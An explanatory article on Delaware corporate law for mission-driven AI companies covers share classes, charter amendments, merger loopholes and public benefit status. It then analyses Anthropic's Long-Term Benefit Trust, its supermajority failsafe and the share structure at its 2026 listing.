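# Share structures and amendment provisions in the governance of mission-driven AI companies

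## How shares, boards and charters decide who controls a company

Several AI companies describe themselves as working for the public as well as for their investors. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both raise money by selling shares, and shareholders can ordinarily replace a company's directors, rewrite its founding document or sell the whole business. Founders who want a stated purpose to survive that power have to build controls into the company's legal structure, such as a special share, a high voting threshold or a trust that picks directors. These controls vary from firm to firm, but the American firms are largely governed by the company law of Delaware, which applies to Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and many other US corporations.

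Whether a control would hold against a determined majority depends on who elects most of the board, who can change that arrangement and by what vote, what investors without votes can still do, and who can go to court over the mission. Delaware law sets a default for each, and a company can replace most of these defaults in the right document.

### What a share gives its holder

A share carries economic rights, which are claims on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company or its owners wind it up. It usually also carries votes on who sits on the board and on a short list of large decisions. Under section 212 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, in the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2012), each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so by default votes come with economic rights. The charter (formally the certificate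 of incorporation) is the founding document that a company files with the state, and it sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each.

Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. A company can therefore sell non-voting shares, which have economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one, or adopt a dual-class structure, in which the founders' shares usually carry more votes than everyone else's. If a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares have one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes while owning a tenth of the shares. Under Section 212, a majority is measured in votes rather than shares when a charter departs from one vote per share, so this founder alone is a majority when the shareholders vote together. Section 151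 also lets voting powers depend on an outside event, so long as the charter spells out how. This allows a company to include a sunset, a term that ends special voting rights on a date or when a stated event occurs.

Shareholders elect directors, who manage the company or hire people to do so. The election normally happens at an annual meeting. If a company goes 13 months without holding one, or 30 days past the date it had set, section 211 of the Delaware Code allows any shareholder or director to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes, to order one. The sitting directors stay in the meantime, because under section 141 a director holds office until a successor arrives or the director resigns or is removed. For the same reason, an incumbent stays in place if the person with the power to elect a director does not use it.

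H2O's *DGCL Sec. 216*, a page in an open legal casebook, explains that by default the candidates with the most votes fill the board seats, whether or not any of them has a majority. A holder with 51 of 100 votes can cast all 51 for a candidate for each seat, so just over half the votes is ordinarily enough to elect the whole board.

A charter can break that link by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. These shares may have little or no economic value and no vote on anything else. Anthropic's Class T shares are an example. They are held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

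### Charter, bylaws and side agreements

A company's bylaws set internal rules on matters such as meetings and officers, and the charter overrides them if the two conflict. Section 109, in the Delaware Code's *Formation*, allows bylaws to cover almost anything about running the company, provided they do not conflict with the law or the charter.

For a mission control, how each document can be amended matters more than which one ranks higher. Voting shareholders can amend the bylaws without the board's consent, and the charter may give directors the same power without taking it from shareholders. Shareholders, and possibly directors, can therefore change a control that is only in the bylaws. This is a good reason for a company that is serious about a control to put it in the charter.

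Shareholder agreements sit outside the ranking. They are contracts that bind the people who sign them. Investors use them, for example, to commit to voting for certain directors, and the Court of Chancery can hear disputes over voting agreements as well as charters. But these agreements do not change the charter, and the signatories can usually amend them among themselves. Outsiders may never see the terms, because a company files its charter with the state but has no general duty to file its shareholders' contracts.

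### Changing the charter

Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, gives the procedure for amending a charter. The board first adopts a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. The change passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote then approve it. The company files a certificate with the state, and the new text takes effect.

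An amendment that needs a majority of all outstanding votes is harder to pass than it looks, because shares that aren't voted count, in effect, as votes against. If the owners of only 80 out of 100 votes take part, the amendment still needs 51, which is about 64% of the votes present.

The order of the steps also matters, because the board must act before shareholders vote. A charter is not a "forever" contract, as H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242* puts it, but shareholders cannot start an amendment themselves or pass one without the board's support. The board's resolution can even reserve the right to drop an amendment after shareholders approve it. Whoever elects most of the directors therefore has some influence over the amendment process, even without owning any ordinary votes. That influence is limited because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they may come to disagree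 with whoever elected them.

A majority of all votes is sometimes not enough. Section 242(b)(2) gives a class of shares its own separate vote, a class vote, if an amendment would

- raise or lower the number of shares of that class which the company may issue,
- change the par value of the shares (a nominal price that the charter assigns to them), or
- alter the powers, preferences or special rights of the class so as to hurt it.

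Holders of a class of shares vote as a class on any charter amendment that would weaken those shares, even if the shares are otherwise non-voting, and a majority of the class must agree. This is the main protection the statute gives investors without votes against a rewritten charter. The protection is stronger still for a share that elects directors when one holder owns the entire class, because that holder can veto any such amendment.

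The class vote has limits. A charter can remove the class vote on the number of authorised shares, so that a general majority decides how many more a company may create. Where an amendment harms only one series within a class (a subdivision with its own terms), only that series votes. The courts have also read the class-vote requirement narrowly. The *Delaware Business Litigation Report*, a blog by the law firm Morris James, describes a January 2024 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that the right to sue is not a "power" of a class under section 242(b)(2). The amendment in that case affected shareholders' ability to bring claims, and it passed without separate class approval. Shareholders can therefore lose something that matters to them without getting a class vote, if what they lose is not a power, preference or special right of their class.

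Companies on a stock exchange also have an easier way to change the authorised number of shares of a listed class or to combine existing shares into fewer. They need only more votes cast in favour than against, so shareholders who do not vote no longer count as opposed. Unless the charter has switched off the class vote on authorised numbers, the class must also approve an increase or decrease in that number by more votes for than against. A revision in force since August 1, 2026 makes clear that switching off that class vote does not by itself opt a company out of the easier rule. The easier rule does not apply to changes in the rights attached to shares.

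Charters can also make amendment harder. Section 102(b)(4) permits a supermajority clause, which requires more than a simple majority for the actions it names, and section 242(b)(4) requires the same greater vote to alter or repeal the clause itself. Without this second rule, holders of 51% of the votes could delete a 75% requirement and then act by simple majority. Section 242(b)(4) covers altering and repealing but not adopting, so unless the charter provides otherwise, a bare majority can adopt a clause that it can't later remove. Founders who control the votes in the early years can use this, and so, in principle, can anyone else who has a majority and the board's support for long enough to file one amendment.

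### What a merger can remove

These protections all come from section 242, but section 251 governs mergers. Under section 251, the boards of both companies approve an agreement that sets which company survives, which charter governs it, and what the other company's shares become. Holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must also approve the agreement. Section 251(c) of the Delaware Code (2024) requires that holders of non-voting shares receive at least 20 days' notice of the meeting, but section 251 gives them no vote and has no class vote like the one in section 242. Delaware courts treat the two sections as independent, so a company may use a merger to make a change that its shareholders could have blocked as a charter amendment.

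A company can eliminate a right in its charter by merger, without an outside buyer or a charter amendment. It sets up an empty subsidiary whose charter lacks the right, then merges itself into the subsidiary. The old charter ceases to exist, and the right ends with it.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998) arose from a merger planned by Avatex Corporation, which had common shares and two series of preferred shares. Preferred shares generally rank ahead of common shares for payment. In April 1998 Avatex created a subsidiary, Xetava, and announced the next day that Avatex would merge into it. Preferred holders would receive about 73% of Xetava's common stock and common holders about 27%. The investors who sued alleged that Avatex was in such poor condition that all its value belonged to the preferred holders. On their account, the merger would have given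 more than a quarter of the company to holders of worthless shares.

Holders of one of the two series, the First Series, had no ordinary votes, but a clause required two-thirds of them to consent to any "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter that materially harmed their rights, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery nonetheless sided with Avatex, following Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft, an earlier case in which holders of preferred shares with a similar clause had lost. The court in that case reasoned that the harm came from converting their shares into something else, which section 251 permits, and that the change to the charter was only a by-product.

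The Supreme Court reversed because the clause, unlike the one in Warner, mentioned merger and consolidation. Avatex argued that those words covered only a merger that Avatex itself survived with an amended charter. The court answered that a consolidation replaces every participating company with a new one, so a clause that mentions consolidation must also cover charters that cease to exist. It concluded that a merger repeals a charter when it makes the charter a legal nullity.

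Warner remains good law, and the court explained how a clause's wording determines whether holders can vote on a merger. A right to vote on "amendment, alteration or repeal" gives no vote on a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives holders a vote when the merger eliminates the protected terms and harms them. A broader clause grants a vote on any merger. Avatex's other preferred series had a two-thirds vote on amendments, but its clause lacked the added words, and the investors who sued conceded that their appeal did not involve that series' rights.

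The opinion concerns preferred stock and did not address the claims that the directors had acted unfairly, so a holder whose charter lacks the merger wording might still have other grounds to sue. But its principle, that courts will not presume special rights the charter does not clearly express, probably applies equally to a share that exists to protect a mission. Anyone reading such a charter should look for the merger wording early.

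### Public benefit status

An ordinary company's directors answer to its shareholders. Since August 1, 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with shares and investors whose charter must name one or more specific public benefits. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

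The duty to balance is loose. A director satisfies it if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, the failure is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides that it is. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter remove directors' liability for money damages, with exceptions that include disloyalty and bad faith, so a typical company can shield its directors from damages for such failures. Public benefit corporation status therefore gives directors good legal protection if they want to favour the mission, but puts rather little pressure on them to do so.

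Reporting requirements are also light. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information about that progress, and an assessment of how it did. It does not have to publish the statement or use an outside assessor unless its charter or bylaws require it. Many other states require more, such as independent evaluations, a designated benefit director or officer, and annual public reports, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020).

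Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty on account of the public benefit to employees, customers or members of the public who own no stock. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is a $2 billion holding, which few investors have, but a $2 million holding is enough once the company lists its shares.

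Investors without votes seem to qualify, since the section refers to shares. This is less certain for unlisted companies. When a charter gives some shares more or less than one vote, Section 212 converts proportions of shares into proportions of votes. Read literally, this rule could apply to the 2% and exclude non-voting holders, though a lawyer could argue either side. The $2 million alternative does not raise this problem because it is a market value.

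Until July 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) needed approval from two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to delete or change its stated benefit, or to merge into a company that lacked the same commitment. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020) lowered the requirement to a majority for conversion by either amendment or merger. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) noted that the act also made it easier to become a PBC. The only part of the old section 363 that remains is a bar on mergers between a PBC and a nonprofit corporation without stock.

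The two-thirds rule was in the statute, and section 242(b)(4) protects only supermajority requirements in a company's own charter. The legislature could therefore lower the threshold for every existing PBC at once, and companies that had relied on the statute lost their protection the day the governor signed the change. A company that had copied the two-thirds requirement into its charter should have kept it. Companies do give up benefit status, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, did under Nevada's version of the law.

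### A company with 100 votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each. The founders hold 40, a venture fund holds 26, and employees and small investors hold the other 34. The charter commits the company to publishing safety tests before each product release, and a supermajority clause requires at least 75% of the votes to change that commitment.

The fund's 26 votes give it a veto, because everyone else together has 74, one short of the 75 needed. With 25 votes it would have no veto, because the others would have exactly 75. The founders can also block a change, as can the small holders if they act together, which is difficult in practice. The founders and the small holders cannot use their 74 votes to remove the 75% clause first, because that also takes 75 votes.

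Shares can lose their votes by converting into a non-voting class, since Section 151 allows conversion into another class at the holder's option. Investors sometimes accept non-voting stock for a better price or because the company offers nothing else. Each share that loses its vote increases the voting power of the remaining voting shares but doesn't change how dividends and sale proceeds are divided.

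| | Votes in total | Founders | Fund | Small holders | Votes for an ordinary amendment | Votes under the 75% clause | Smallest blocking stake under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shares vote | 100 | 40% | 26% | 34% | 51 | 75 | 26 |
| Small holders convert 20 shares | 80 | 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 41 | 60 | 21 |
| Small holders convert all 34 | 66 | 60.6% | 39.4% | none | 34 | 50 | 17 |
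| Only the fund converts, 16 shares | 84 | 47.6% | 11.9% | 40.5% | 43 | 63 | 22 |

If all the small holders convert, the founders go from 40% of the votes to 60.6% without buying any shares, and they can elect the entire board. They still cannot change the safety commitment without the fund's consent, because the fund now holds far more votes than it needs to block them. If the fund converts instead, it keeps 26% of the economic rights but has only ten votes. It loses its veto because the other holders have 74 votes and need only 63 to change the commitment.

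Without the 75% clause, a board resolution and 51 of the 100 votes could remove the commitment, even if the other 49 were opposed. The founders, for example, would need only eleven votes from the small holders. The same 51 votes could end the company's PBC status, if it has one. Before July 2020, that would have taken 67 votes, so 34 could have blocked it.

In the final case, the charter again has the clause requiring 75 votes, but the clause covers only an "amendment" of the charter. The board proposes to merge the company into an empty subsidiary whose charter leaves out the commitment. Under the reasoning in Warner, 51 votes are enough to approve the merger, and the fund cannot block it with its 26. If the clause also includes the words that the First Series had in Avatex, the board again needs 75 votes.

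## Anthropic's trust while the company was private, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, made the company a public benefit corporation (PBC). When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that the law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public interest but gives them little reason to, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company expected this to matter more in AI than in most industries, because many of the people AI might harm, for example through economic disruption or a national security failure, have no contract with an AI firm and so cannot negotiate over those harms. Anthropic therefore made the Trust a shareholder with the power to choose directors but almost no financial claim on the company.

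### Creating the trust

Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers and academics look for weaknesses in the design. When its Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares and issued them to the trust. It also gave Series C and later investors their own board seat.

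Class T stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number it can elect grew over time. It also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions by the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter as amended in September 2026: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. That amendment also combined the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one.

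*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the outside lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust". Trustees usually manage property for named beneficiaries, but those of a purpose trust must pursue a stated aim instead. Anthropic's trustees must see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects, which is also the company's own aim. They therefore have to consider investors too, and are not a safety regulator inside the company. Five voting trustees make the decisions, while a Delaware trust institution holds a few administrative powers that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

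Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its mission as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", whereas later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

A separate agreement lets trustees ask the company for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or because the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

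### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who cannot veto their choice.

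Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust had replaced neither by June 2024. Anthropic announced the next trustee, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), published on October 21, 2026, lists the trustees as Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving.

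Cuéllar's move is awkward for the trust's independence. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, but one who may later want a senior job there has some reason to stay on good terms with its management. The trust's expertise has also shifted. Christiano researched AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and none of the four trustees in October 2026 comes from that field. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

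### From one board seat to a majority

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It gained the right to elect a second in July 2024 and a third in November 2024. Holders of voting common stock and of voting preferred stock elected the rest. The trust was slow to use its right, as the table shows.

| Date | Directors the trust could elect | Directors in office | Directors the trust had chosen |
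|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 4 | 1 (Jay Kreps) |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 5 | 2 (Reed Hastings joins) |
| February 2026 | a majority | 6 | 3 (Chris Liddell joins) |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 7 | 4 (Vas Narasimhan joins) |
| May 2026 | 4 of 7 | 6 | 3 (Kreps leaves) |

The trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Kreps, a software entrepreneur, until May 2024. When Liddell joined, Anthropic listed five other directors, so the trust's three appointees, Kreps, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Hastings, were still only half of the board. The appointment of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave them a majority, as Anthropic confirmed. Tarre (2026) reported the appointment on April 15 in *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer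 to board*. By then the trust had held the right to a majority for about 17 months.

Kreps resigned the following month, and as of October 7, 2026 the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. loops points out that the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is one of the three chosen by other shareholders, so for more than four months his side could win any tied vote in which he had no conflict.

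The trust keeps its power when a seat is empty, because the trustees can fill it whenever they choose. They may have good reasons to wait for the right person, and a director appointed in a hurry could be worse than none. But filling a seat takes time, and some threats to the trust could develop quickly. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. For most of the following two years, trustees who wanted a board majority to stop such a deal would have had to find and elect at least one more director within those five days.

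Even a full set of trust appointees could not always have acted alone. Earlier versions of the charter required approval of certain matters, listed in an unpublished investor agreement, from either 61% of the directors or the director whom the preferred investors elected. The trust's appointees would have fallen just short with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (about 57%). The September 2026 charter no longer contains this requirement.

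### The shareholders' failsafe

The lawyers describe three ways to change the trust or its powers. Trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one between themselves, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board, probably because trustees could then have picked directors who would agree with them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

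Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It expected trustees to agree to most changes, but it thought that new structures rarely work on the first attempt and that shareholders needed a way out of a bad one. Anthropic gave no percentages for the required supermajority but said it would grow with the trust's power, because the company would have learned more by then and the stakes would be higher.

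The percentages became public in June 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. The blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause, which the charter calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold". Shareholders could meet the threshold with either a high share of all votes or the support of three separate groups.

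| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single vote:** all voting shares | at least 75% | at least 85% |
| **Three-group vote:** founders' voting common stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | more than 50% | at least 75% |

Class T and non-voting preferred stock do not count under either method. The founders' threshold applies only to the three-group vote, which also requires both groups of preferred investors to agree.

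The higher thresholds took effect one year after what the charter calls the Final Phase-In Date, when the trust gained the right to elect its third director. A commenter under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted the definition of that date as the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion. The fundraising condition was met first, and the date fell in November 2024, so the board made its determination around March 2024. The 85% rule therefore began in November 2025, and the trust's right to a board majority had only the weaker protection for its first year.

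A charter amendment that changed the trust's powers also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five that means four directors, so any two could block it. The trust's own appointees could do so from May 2025, when Hastings joined Kreps. In the year before that, four directors were in office, one of them chosen by the trust. If the charter ignores empty seats, the other three made up exactly 75% of the board and could have approved an amendment over that director's objection.

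It is doubtful that shareholders could have removed the trust's powers through the charter. The trust owns all of Class T, so it can use its class vote under section 242 to veto any amendment that harms the shares' special rights. The board would also have to propose the amendment, and the trustees can replace the directors they elect. AI Lab Watch read one article of the charter as barring Anthropic from disempowering the trust while Class T exists, and another as letting only the trust decide to convert the shares. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy" because it conflicts with the threshold, and suspected that he had misunderstood. But loops reached a similar view of the 2026 charter, in which converting Class T requires both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes.

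The failsafe is therefore probably in the trust agreement, the unpublished contract that governs the trustees. A change to that agreement could alter who the trustees are or what they must do without changing the rights of Class T. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement, the charter and the other key contracts use one "harmonized" set of amendment procedures. If so, the percentages in the charter are the best available guide to what the trust agreement required for an amendment.

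### Who could have reached the thresholds

Anthropic has not published a full count of its votes for these years, but the rules and some partial figures rule out several coalitions.

The three-group vote always required founders' support. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven founders' holdings on September 30, 2026, which ranged from about 241 to 245 million shares each. Any three founders held at most about 43% of the founders' combined shares, any four at least about 57%, any five less than 72%, and any six more than 85%. If the stakes were similarly equal in earlier years, four founders could have met the first threshold, but the later one takes six. Since November 2025, any two founders have therefore been able to block this way of changing the trust. The share figures include some stock options, which the charter may not count, but excluding them would change the result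 only if they were very unevenly spread.

Holders of just over half of the Series A shares could block the same vote with less than 7% of all preferred stock. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data vendor's estimate, lists about 48.6 million Series A shares out of roughly 361 million preferred shares. Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work, was among the investors in 2021, so some of those holders may have cared about the trust for its own sake, though they could have sold their shares since.

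In the single vote, holders of just over 25% of the votes could block a change before November 2025, and holders of just over 15% could afterwards. If the founders together held enough to block a change, outsiders and employees could not have made one without the support of at least one founder.

Preferred investors probably could not have reached the 75% or 85% threshold alone. Some of the 361 million preferred shares in the 2024 figures had no vote. Even if each had one, together they would have made up 75% of the total only if fewer than about 120 million common shares were voting, and 85% only if fewer than about 64 million were. Notice.co lists 760 million common shares, far more than either limit, but that is probably the number Anthropic was allowed to issue rather than the number in circulation, so it does not prove the point by itself. Later funding rounds added preferred shares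 and would have narrowed the gap.

| Coalition | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google, whose stakes carry no votes | no | no |
| Preferred investors without any founder | only with 75% of all votes, which is unlikely | only with 85%, which is less likely still |
| Founders without preferred investors | only with 75% of all votes, including employees' shares | only with 85% |
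| Four founders, with a majority of Series A and of other voting preferred stock | yes | no, unless together they had 85% of all votes |
| Six founders, with a majority of Series A and three-quarters of other voting preferred stock | yes | yes |

The trust was therefore mainly at risk from founders and investors acting together, and much less from outside investors alone. This arrangement fits the stated purpose of protecting investors, who could escape a trust that had gone badly wrong if they persuaded nearly all the founders. It is less reassuring for the public, because a safeguard for the mission matters most when founders and investors agree that the mission has become too expensive.

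### The charge that the trust might be powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), written for AI Lab Watch before he had the charter, Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety over profit, but had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Nobody outside the company knew what supermajority could override the trustees, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. The company and large shareholders could also "enforce" the trust, though it was unclear what that meant. Anthropic had not said whether the trust had elected its promised director, or who the trustees were at the time.

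On this argument, shareholders' power could matter even if they never used it, because trustees who expect to be overruled may avoid decisions that would lead shareholders to use it. Stein-Perlman also argued that publishing the percentage would be easy for Anthropic, so the most likely reason it had not done so was that the percentage looked bad. He did not claim that the trust should be as strong as possible, and he accepted that someone might need power over it if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

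Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, had already written that the company saw it as a "modest experiment" and that the shareholders' override was a safeguard for investors against the trustees. Anthropic said it was not yet ready to hold the structure up as an example. Protecting investors is a fair reason to have an override, because few would put money into a company whose directors answered to a small, untested group that nobody could remove. It doesn't explain why the company did not disclose the percentages needed for an override.

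The charter settled the question of thresholds, mostly in Anthropic's favour. Stein-Perlman at first called the early thresholds "pretty low", but tentatively judged the threshold "super reasonable" after trying to work out who held which shares. The worry about Amazon and Google ended once it became public that neither held voting shares.

The enforcement worry also has a plausible answer. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue trustees for breaking its terms, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement give that right to others. Someone Stein-Perlman consulted told him such clauses are normal and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this. But the lawyers name only the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough as able to enforce the trust's purpose, and the trustees are supposed to balance their interests against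 the public's. If the trustees neglected the mission in the company's favour, the company and these shareholders would have the least reason to sue.

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman noted that the trust had replaced neither Matheny nor Christiano and had left a second board seat empty. The trust has since appointed four more trustees and three more directors, which counters the suggestion that it might never act. But more than a year passed between Christiano's departure and Fontaine's appointment, and in October 2026 both the trust and the board still had a vacancy.

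The trust agreement was still unpublished on October 7, 2026, according to loops, who expected that the stock-market listing might make it public. A voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed was also unpublished, and outsiders did not know whether it committed the trustees to choosing directors in a certain way. Once the company is listed, founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust under the new charter.

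## Anthropic's five share classes at its 2026 stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board, but a single new share gave the seven founders a majority in almost every other shareholder vote. Anthropic added that share late in drafting its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, notes that the first of seven drafts had no founder share and relied on the trust alone.

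### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, lists five classes of common stock. The company offered only Class A shares to the public. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion or transfer | When it ends |
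|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes | Does not convert | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Anthropic issues it only to employees | When Class F ends |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of general votes | None | Tight limits on transfer | After too few founders remain, or if Founder LLC dissolves |
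| Anthropic Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer | No end date |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None | Under the September 2026 charter, converts only with the trust's consent | No end date |

The number of Class E votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, and these votes matter mainly for changes to the trust's powers.

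Trading Center, an Italian finance site, reports that the public paid $83 for each Class A share at the listing and that technology partners paid the same price in a private sale for each Class N share, which has no vote. The partners may have had commercial reasons to accept shares without votes, and an unaffiliated buyer of those shares would generally get votes with them. Still, the equal price is what one would expect if Class A votes rarely decide anything.

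### How one share always carries 50.1%

Class F has no fixed number of votes. Trading Center cites the article of the final charter under which Class F's votes are recalculated from those of all the other shares. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that summarised the final prospectus, the calculation uses the date that determines who may vote at each meeting.

To have 50.1% of the total, Class F needs 501 votes for every 499 that the other shares carry. If Anthropic issues enough Class A shares to double the others' votes from 499 to 998, Class F's votes rise from 501 to 1,002, which is still 50.1% of the total. The charter requires fractions to be rounded up, so Class F's portion can never fall below 50.1%. With 1,000 other votes, for example, the exact figure is just over 1,004, so Class F gets 1,005.

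In a typical dual-class company, each founder share has a fixed number of votes, so the founders' portion of the total vote shrinks as the company issues more stock. The next table compares Class F with a hypothetical founder share that always has 501 votes.

| Votes of all other shares | Imaginary fixed share: votes | Its part of the total | Class F: votes | Its part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
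| 499 | 501 | 50.1% | 501 | 50.1% |
| 998 | 501 | 33.4% | 1,002 | 50.1% |
| 4,990 | 501 | 9.1% | 5,010 | 50.1% |

According to Trading Center, Anthropic issued 1,103,351,354 new Class A shares in the November offering. The formula gave Class F about 1.108 billion votes to match them. Founder LLC had paid $7 for the Class F share, which carried votes but no claim on profits.

New Class A shares dilute the existing holders of Class A, including the founders in their personal capacity, because the same 49.9% of the vote is split among more shares. An investor with 50 of the 499 votes in the first row has 5% of the total, which falls to 2.5% after Class A doubles.

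The founders' share will usually exceed 50.1% of the votes cast, since many Class A holders will not vote. If 70% of them vote, Class F accounts for about 59% of the total. Founder LLC can also use its class vote to veto a charter amendment that would remove the formula, and the trust has the same power for Class T.

### How the founders decide

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

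Each of Founder LLC's seven members has one vote on how to use the Class F share, whatever their own stake in the company, and a majority decides. Any four members can therefore direct the share's 50.1% of the vote. The other three can vote their personal Class A shares the other way, because the Class F rules do not bind those shares, but they would lose a general vote even if every other Class A holder joined them. Libnanews reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, so four votes are not always enough.

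If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes cast, provided that enough holders take part. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% in favour of a proposal and 40% against, Class F's votes are split the same way, so the public in effect decides the matter. The Legal 500's lawyer "would not have thought to default the tie-breaker to the public", and expects advisers to large shareholders to ask about deadlocks first.

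But deadlocks should be rare while all seven founders are members, because seven votes on a yes-or-no question cannot tie. A tie would require an abstention or a choice among three or more options, such as several candidates for one board seat. Ties become more likely if a founder leaves and the number of members is even.

The founders' personal shares also seem to count in the Class A split. The holdings Financial Express lists add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, so the founders would still have a lot of influence over how the share votes even if they deadlocked.

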